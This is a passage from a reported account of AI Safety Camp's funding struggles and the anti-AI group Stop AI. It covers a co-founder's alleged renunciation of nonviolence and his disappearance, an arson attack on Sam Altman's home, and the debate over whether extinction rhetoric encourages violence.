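Ellen's reputation affected fundraising for AI Safety Camp, which was already short of money. On 21 January 2025 Ellen posted an appeal titled "We don't want to post again 'This might be the last AI Safety Camp'" on the Effective Altruism Forum. At one point that winter the organisers had raised only about $6,000, and the fundraiser would fail if they did not reach $15,000 by 1 February.

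In an online discussion of the fundraiser, a former participant who had somewhat enjoyed the camp wrote that they could no longer support it with Ellen in charge. They objected to his "anti-AI-art crusades" and "stop AI" activism, and thought these probably made the camp do more harm than good.

Another critic, who thought that stopping AI was "pretty reasonable and good", wrote that Ellen seemed to have "gone off the deep end" and that they would otherwise consider filling the funding gap themselves. When Ellen asked what the problem was, the critic answered that he kept making incomprehensible arguments with great confidence and got upset when people explained what was wrong with them. The critic had also heard at least three or four conversations in which people hesitated to join the camp because of him. Leaving Stop AI would not have resolved this complaint, which was about Ellen's judgment.

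A fellow organiser replied that each team member could accept projects independently, and that Ellen had not yet accepted one they would have rejected. They could not see how his unusual views would have lowered the quality of the research.

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher who had taken part in the sixth camp, agreed with some of the criticism. He had argued with Ellen at length about whether a superintelligent AI could control the effects of evolution on its own parts. He liked Ellen but thought he was wrong in the way the word "crank" suggests. He still gave $5,500 to the eleventh camp, because the camp's results had been very good and he doubted that anything better would replace it.

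Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, made the clearest objection to the activism. He gave $1,000 to show support, and explained why he hesitated to give much more. He was "specifically hesitant to fund the stop/pause agenda that Remmelt supports", partly because he disliked the polarisation it caused. He said that if he had to choose a side, he might well decide that getting AGI sooner would be good. He also hesitated because he did not know the organisers well, could not understand why other donors were holding back, and had heard good things about Linda Linsefors, who was leaving the team.

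Ellen replied that the camp had hosted about five stop/pause projects each year in 2024 and 2025, and around five times as many others. Most of the programme was ordinary safety research, so a donor who disliked his politics would mainly be funding other work. But he added that he was most excited by the prospect of more stop/pause projects in 2026. He also wrote that some former participants had gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that this would be a reason not to donate.

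Linsefors, another of the camp's organisers, would have been no more reassuring to someone with Chen's views. She supported all the stop/pause projects, and it had been her idea to put them first on the camp's website so that more people would notice them. Her only disagreement with Ellen was that she thought researchers should also keep working on technical alignment.

A former participant who had founded an effective altruism group and an AI safety group in Hungary analysed the camp's money problems and suggested letting donors pay for research without paying for advocacy, which Ellen could move into a separate organisation. Ellen disliked the idea. He thought the team would split into factions raising money for themselves, and he did not want one organiser to be paid less than another. Both organisers also spent at least half their time running the whole programme, so there was no simple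 way to divide their salaries between research and advocacy.

The same analysis also claimed that it would be "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of AI safety work, to be associated with Ellen. The official who had led the relevant team there and evaluated the camp for funding corrected this, saying that the camp leaders' involvement in Stop AI's protests had played no part in the decision not to fund it, which came before the post that the analysis cited. The official added that involvement in protests would be quite unlikely to matter much by itself in decisions about training programmes. The author then added a note to the analysis pointing to the correction.

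This is good evidence about one funder's decision, and about the protests in particular. Ellen's public image may still have done harm. Another of the camp's organisers said in the same discussion that his image was the only obstacle to funding they knew of, but that the camp would not exist without him. The organiser suggested that embarrassed donors could give anonymously, as some had before.

Ellen's effect is hard to separate from everything else that was going wrong. Linsefors pointed out that money for AI safety had been scarce since the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the field's main donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had denied the camp a main grant, although some of its advisers had awarded $30,000 in smaller ones. The fund's general explanation was that about 100 projects had applied and money had become tighter.

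The eleventh edition raised about $45,000, well short of the $300,000 that would have covered stipends for everyone but enough to run a camp with 25 projects. Two gifts, of $20,000 and $12,020, made up about 70% of the total. Because the camp relied on so few large donors, it could survive a lot of disapproval, but gaining or losing one such donor made a big difference.

The camp's fundraising seems to have recovered even after Kirchner's disappearance brought Stop AI much worse publicity. Around the start of 2026, a donor gave $40,000 to the camp's twelfth edition through Manifund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations until the end of March. In their appeal for that edition, the organisers said they wanted to help start new projects in neglected areas, "particularly for slowing down AI development".

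## Kirchner's break with nonviolence and Ellen's response

Stop AI broke the law openly but had a rule against violence. Its members consulted *The Methods of Nonviolent Action*, a 1973 book by the political scientist Gene Sharp, which lists sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and "seeking imprisonment" among its tactics. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, Ellen announced the October 2024 sit-in and stressed the word "peacefully".

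Stop AI and PauseAI also both said that they did not permit "even joking about violence", according to Weiss-Blatt in Techdirt. Stop AI does not seem to have held its founders to this. In September 2024 Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precautions proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". He was not asking anyone to shoot them, but a group that forbids jokes about violence could hardly allow the remark. Stop AI may not have had this rule yet, and there is no sign that anyone disciplined him.

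Reichstadter stayed in the group for almost another year. UnHerd reports that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes but kept ties to the group, while Stop AI later said it had removed him. Neither account gives his violent language as the reason. Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with Stop AI when Kaufmyn went on trial in 2026, which suggests the break was not complete.

Kirchner had publicly committed to nonviolence many times, and his friends say they believed him. He did talk about AI developers as criminals, saying at a protest outside OpenAI that anyone found guilty of trying to build superintelligence should be tried for "the attempted murder of everybody on Earth". The remark appears in KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026), a radio profile of Hall, whom members had elected leader in October 2025.

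### The week of 16 November 2025

Hall had joined in June 2025 and moved into a house with the three core members, none of whom had a day job. He told KALW that they often fought, partly from stress and partly because they agreed on little except the need to stop superintelligence. Hall and some others did not fully support the gloomy tone of Kirchner's messages, and Hall thought this had made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared".

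Most of what is known about the next few days comes from Hall and Kaufmyn, who spoke to The Atlantic. The magazine could not reach Kirchner, so his side is missing.

On Sunday 16 November, Kirchner argued at a planning meeting about the wording of messages for an upcoming demonstration. He left, saying he would go ahead with his idea alone. That evening, according to Hall, Kirchner demanded access to the group's money. Hall says he refused because Kirchner's manner made him worry about how Kirchner would spend it, and that Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for concussion. Hall showed the magazine his discharge form, which supports his account of the hospital visit but cannot show who hit him.

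Hall says that Kirchner apologised the next morning but was exasperated by the movement's slow progress. He remembers Kirchner saying, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." This remark is the main evidence that Kirchner had rejected nonviolence in principle rather than just lost his temper. In a later statement, Stop AI also mentioned remarks "renouncing nonviolence", but it was probably relying on Hall too.

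Members called the San Francisco police that day to say they were worried about what Kirchner might do, but nothing came of the call. The group expelled him but kept the matter private. According to the group, he had accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done, and members were still in contact with him on Thursday evening.

Just before 4 a.m. on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He and the other defendants in the blockade case had invited reporters to the courthouse steps at 8 that morning. When he missed that day's court hearing, members went to his flat in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. KALW reported that his phone and laptop were on the bed and his bicycle and camping gear were missing. The group then called the police again and warned the major AI companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco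 offices the same day, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*.

### Conflicting accounts of a threat

Shortly before 11 a.m. that Friday, the police received a 911 call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. On a recording of police radio traffic, a speaker names a suspect and says he may have bought weapons and intended to go to other OpenAI sites. OpenAI told its staff that he had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Its security team added that there was "no indication of active threat activity", but asked people to remove their badges when they left and avoid wearing the company's logo.

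The police later warned that Kirchner could be armed and dangerous. According to a San Francisco Standard report that Techdirt quotes, people who called the police that day said he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people".

Stop AI's statement of 22 November was much more cautious. Hall had feared that Kirchner might get a weapon to use against AI company employees, but until Thursday the group had not believed he had one or could get one. It was now concerned that he might be a danger to himself or others, and was "unaware of any specific threat that has been issued".

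These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The police were repeating what callers had told them, and some of those callers were Stop AI members. A warning that Kirchner might hurt someone could have become a report of a threat as it passed from caller to dispatcher to company. Or another caller may have heard something that the group had not. It is impossible to tell which happened without the calls themselves.

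City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, reported that according to the group, Hall had refused to let Kirchner use the group's funds to buy a weapon. The group had said only that Hall refused him access to the money and afterwards feared that he might look for a weapon. City Journal was more careful about the 911 call, writing that it was unclear whether the man making threats was Kirchner.

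No attack on OpenAI's offices followed. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026, and no court has tested the allegations against him.

### Ellen's response

Ellen was worried about Kirchner's safety. He wrote that Kirchner had left the door unlocked and left his laptop and phone behind, and added, "I hope he's alive."

On 5 December 2025, Ellen posted *Journalist's inquiry into a core organiser breaking his nonviolence commitment and leaving Stop AI* on LessWrong under his forum name, Remmelt. The post reproduced long extracts from The Atlantic's article and ended with his own opinions. He wrote that he felt "responsible for not having picked up on the possibility" that Kirchner could act out to this extent. He had known about friction within the group but had not expected this. It would have been hard for him to see much from Hong Kong, though Hall and the others, who saw Kirchner every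 day, don't seem to have expected it either.

One reader replied that Stop AI had handled this very well, because it had removed Kirchner, gone to the police and publicly disavowed him. That seems mostly right. The group also warned the companies it was campaigning against, though doing so obviously hurt its own reputation. But its public statement ended with a message to Kirchner that included "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found this badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people feared that a co-founder of the group might be coming to hurt them.

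Ellen also asked people to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. He thought such talk could cause panic, and that the public would ridicule the people who had said it if the date passed without this happening. He also worried that it would damage the reputation of the whole movement, including people who had never made the prediction.

This request was easy for Ellen because he had never believed in such short timescales. He objected to the date and had not changed his mind about extinction. The request was much more awkward for his colleagues, who were preparing a legal defence that required an emergency. Someone who expects AGI to become lethal at some unknown point in the distant future cannot easily argue that OpenAI's doors had to be chained shut on a particular Saturday in February.

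### PauseAI US and the new tone at Stop AI

PauseAI US quickly distanced itself from Kirchner in a public statement. It "categorically" condemned violence and threats of violence and said it had not worked with Stop AI since the group's founding. It acknowledged one earlier joint protest with Kirchner, outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024.

The statement also described how PauseAI US controls its protests. Volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers check every sign and reject some, for instance for showing blood, and they forbid figurative language that someone could take as a threat. One volunteer has the job of keeping the pavement clear. At the Stop AI protest that KALW recorded, by contrast, members dressed as grim reapers, with the group's name on their scythes in dripping blood, and chanted that everyone was going to die.

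After Kirchner's disappearance, Hall said that Stop AI would frighten people less and talk more about the better future they could still have, although he thought the truth was frightening. He also suggested a global general strike before AI takes so many jobs that refusing to work has no effect. His optimism is partly religious. He came to Stop AI around the time he was turning to Catholicism, and he told KALW that he firmly believes God wants the group to succeed.

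The plan called for a change of tone but kept the goal of a permanent ban. Hall's account suggests that the new tone contributed to the break, since his disagreement with Kirchner over messaging was one of the causes.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Stop AI came under scrutiny again in April 2026. On 10 April, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to the outside gate. Mission Local (2026) reported that officers responded at about 4:12 a.m. Just after five, they went to Mission Bay, where a man had threatened to burn down the building that houses OpenAI's headquarters. They recognised and arrested him.

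The suspect is Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old college student from Texas. He also allegedly tried to break the headquarters' glass doors with a chair. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson. According to Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026), which quotes the Wall Street Journal, he was carrying an anti-AI document with a section on "our impending extinction". By July he had pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers said he appeared to have acted in an "acute mental-health crisis", without wanting to harm anyone.

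Moreno-Gama had been in contact with both protest groups online, but they told Goldman that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. He joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. One, from 3 December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Elmore said that the server is separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise, and that Moreno-Gama had never had an official role.

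His contact with Stop AI was briefer. The group says that he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting, several months before the attack. No evidence links Kirchner, Reichstadter or Ellen to him.

Stop AI responded to the attack by saying that it had removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". It made sense to include statements, given what Reichstadter had written in 2024.

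### Whether talk of extinction leads to violence

Weiss-Blatt had predicted something like this in December 2024. After Kirchner said that getting arrested was nothing "if we're all gonna die", Weiss-Blatt asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber". In Techdirt a year later, Weiss-Blatt argued that people who believe extinction is imminent will see almost any measure against it as a small sacrifice. Kirchner had reasoned this way about himself in October 2024, when he said on a podcast that his criminal record did not matter if everyone would soon be dead. After the attack on Altman's home, Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious people "even without explicit calls for violence".

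Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, has similarly warned that if the whole future of humanity is at stake, almost any means of saving it can seem proportionate.

The argument is most convincing when applied to language that Stop AI used and most people worried about AI do not. The group called its protests an attempt to slow OpenAI down in its "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". Accusing a company of attempted murder assigns blame in a way that forecasting extinction does not, and most people think it is right to use force against a murderer if nothing else will stop them. Weiss-Blatt's criticism is much broader, however, and extends to writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and to Elmore, who Weiss-Blatt accepts has never advocated violence.

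Ellen answers that many people expect extinction soon and would never act violently. This is true, but it does not refute Weiss-Blatt. Suppose 100,000 people hold the belief and two of them attack someone because of it. The other 99,998 are peaceful, as Ellen says, but if only one in a million similar people without the belief would have done the same, the belief has made violence twenty times as likely. Settling the matter would require comparing the two groups, and there are so few cases that the comparison would be very uncertain. Ellen also conceded part of the point when he requested an end to talk about 2027, since he thought the prediction could make people panic.

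Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it is easy to conflate groups that want to destroy technology by force with those that campaign for regulation or a pause. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups, and that ignoring their concerns could make violence more likely. He gave the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who, he said, turned to violence after nobody listened to their objections to new machinery. Stop AI fits neither category exactly, because it wants governments to destroy existing AI models but rejects using violence to achieve this.

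Kirchner's case cannot settle what causes violence, and it is an odd example of Weiss-Blatt's theory. The only violence he is accused of is punching a fellow activist in a dispute over money, and that activist also believed that AI could kill everyone. Hall's account connects the alleged punch with Kirchner's despair at the movement's progress, but people in small, poor political groups that live and work together have hit each other over much less. Moreno-Gama's alleged document on extinction fits the theory better. But fear of extinction is evidently not the only motive for attacks connected with AI. In the same month, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note saying "no data centers", according to the Wall Street Journal report that Slashdot quotes.

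Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's co-leaders, argued that groups like hers make violence less likely. She told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". That may work for some people, but by Hall's account Kirchner had been organising nonviolently for more than a year and had decided it was too slow. Moreno-Gama stopped posting on Stop AI's forum as soon as he learned that he could not talk about violence there. The rule protected the group, but it also gave others on the forum little chance to argue with him.
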